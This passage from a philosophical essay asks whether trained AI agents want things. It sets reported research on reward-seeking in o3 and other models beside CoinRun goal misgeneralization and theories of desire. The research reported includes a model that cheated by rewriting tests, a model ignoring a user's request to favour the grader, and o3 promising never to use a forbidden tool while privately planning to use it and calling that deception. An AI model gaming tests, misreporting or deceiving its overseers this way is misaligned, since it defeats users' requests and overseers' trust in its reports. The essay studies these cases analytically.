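In each case the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewards finishing, so those documents didn't teach it to break promises. The documents got it to keep its promise only when they said that the grader rewards honesty, and saying that the leadership wanted honesty had very little effect.

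Højmark and colleagues also tested a model that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, where it learned to cheat by rewriting the tests. On one coding choice, the grader's preferences shifted this model's behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. For a second model, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

The o3 results come from a single training run, and the versions tested were never meant for the public. Training on invented documents could also have changed the models in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues looked for simpler explanations of the trend, such as later versions absorbing the documents better, and found none that accounted for it.

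In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post for OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report that o3 reasoned more about how its tasks were graded or overseen over part of its capability training. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues chose for its clarity, the user asks for an odd number, but the model notices a sign that the grader rewards even ones and decides to ignore the user. They also cite Anthropic's work on its Claude Fable 5 model, in which researchers found an internal representation of the grader. When the researchers suppressed it, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training.

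*models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a reply to a post by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, re-examines their transcripts and argues that some of them may not show what the post claims. It also quotes their admission that the kind of reasoning in the transcripts does no harm by itself, and that it may be hard to say whether a model cares about the grade for its own sake.

Turner's claim depends on that last question. A model counts as reward-seeking in these measurements whether it treats the grader's approval as an end or only as a means, for example to avoid further changes to itself. The measurements are strong evidence against the idea that reward always shapes a system without the system noticing it. But they don't show that o3 would choose a high grade for a task it hadn't done over doing the task and getting no grade. To find that out, researchers would need to offer o3 this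 choice when it believed the grade would change nothing else.

Turner can also point out that most reported cheating involves a model finding an unintended way to pass a test. The model may want to pass, or it may have picked up the habit because similar shortcuts worked in training. Only the first explanation looks much like wanting a reward. Habit alone is a poor explanation for o3, because the late version changed its behaviour after reading about what the grader would reward, before any new habit could have formed.

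### Two parties instead of one

Annie herself felt the restlessness, formed the belief about ham and ate the sandwich. In CoinRun, the designers wanted the agent to get the coin, but the agent ran to the wall. The designers knew what they wanted but were wrong about what they had taught the agent. The agent may have had no beliefs about its own aims, in which case it could not have been mistaken about them.

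Russell's account of desire begins with discomfort, but an agent trained on a learned reward needn't feel anything. We have no reason to suppose that an Atari agent is uneasy at the foot of a ladder and content at the top. It stays on the top rung because staying there keeps earning reward, not because the reward has ended any discomfort. Someone who watched only its movements, though, might say it had found what it wanted.

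The clerk who came to care more about running the office than about painting is a closer match for the ladder example, because something he had pursued as a means became an end. But both aims were his, so he could compare them and decide that he didn't mind the change. The agent on the ladder couldn't make that comparison because it never had the designers' aim.

Marklund and colleagues also draw a comparison with evolution. Animals seem to have inborn desires for food and play, which only indirectly affect how many descendants they leave. These desires are a little like a reward for the means rather than the end. But evolution has no intentions, so the desires can't miss what a designer intended. A man who eats a second slice of cake is right that he wants it, even though eating it may do nothing to increase the number of his descendants.

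A language model that follows its grader can resemble Russell's punisher in that its words and actions conflict, but the punisher believes what he says. In one transcript, the late version of o3 was lying, or doing something very like it, when it promised never to use the forbidden tool. It had just written in its private reasoning that it was going to use the tool and that this was deception.

To show mistaken desire in a model, researchers would need one that sincerely reports one aim while acting on another. Højmark and colleagues cite a finding about Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 that partly fits this description. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that it was taking a grader into account, although neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. But a model can leave something unsaid without having a false belief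 about it. Researchers would also have to ask the model why it had acted as it did, and have some way to tell an honest mistake from a lie.

Another difference, according to *Two notions of a goal*, is that people keep learning while they act, but many artificial agents stop learning before deployment. Annie can discover that ham doesn't help and try a nap tomorrow, whereas the trained CoinRun agent will keep running past the coin in new levels, however many it has missed.

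### What does the CoinRun agent want?

The two reward-based theories don't both imply that the CoinRun agent wants to reach the wall, though it is natural to say that it does. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that to want something is to treat it as a reward, while Pober holds that it is to expect, through one's reward system, that the thing will be rewarding. These implications for CoinRun are inferences from the definitions, and the philosophers might not accept them.

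In training, only touching the coin triggered reinforcement, so on Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, if the agent wanted anything, it wanted the coin. It would then be like the traveller who chose a bad way of reaching the city centre. But the traveller would try to get off the train if he saw the city centre through the window, whereas the agent runs past a coin in plain view.

Arpaly and Schroeder could answer that the agent never had a reward system of its own. The reward came from the game, and a separate training program adjusted the agent in response. If we don't count the game and the training program as part of the agent, nothing was ever a reward *for the agent*, so it has no desires and is merely disposed to run to the right, like Quinn's man who turns on radios. If we do count them, the agent wanted the coin during training but stopped wanting anything when the researchers switched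 the training program off. It seems odd that switching it off could remove a desire without changing how the agent plays.

Pober's theory comes closer to the natural answer. The CoinRun agent was trained using a component that predicts how much reward is still to come. Researchers could place a coin in the middle of a level and watch this prediction. On Pober's view, if the prediction rises as the agent approaches the wall and hardly changes near the coin, the agent wants to reach the wall. If it jumps when the coin comes into view, the agent wants the coin, and something else must explain why it runs past.

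This agent also poses a problem for Pober. The prediction helped form the agent's habit of running right, but the finished agent doesn't need it to choose its moves. Researchers use it to calculate prediction errors during training and can delete it afterwards. Pober's main argument relied on the idea that desires move us to act. If a desire has to be what moves the agent, the prediction isn't a desire, and Pober would have to say, as Arpaly and Schroeder might, that the agent runs to the wall without wanting to get there.
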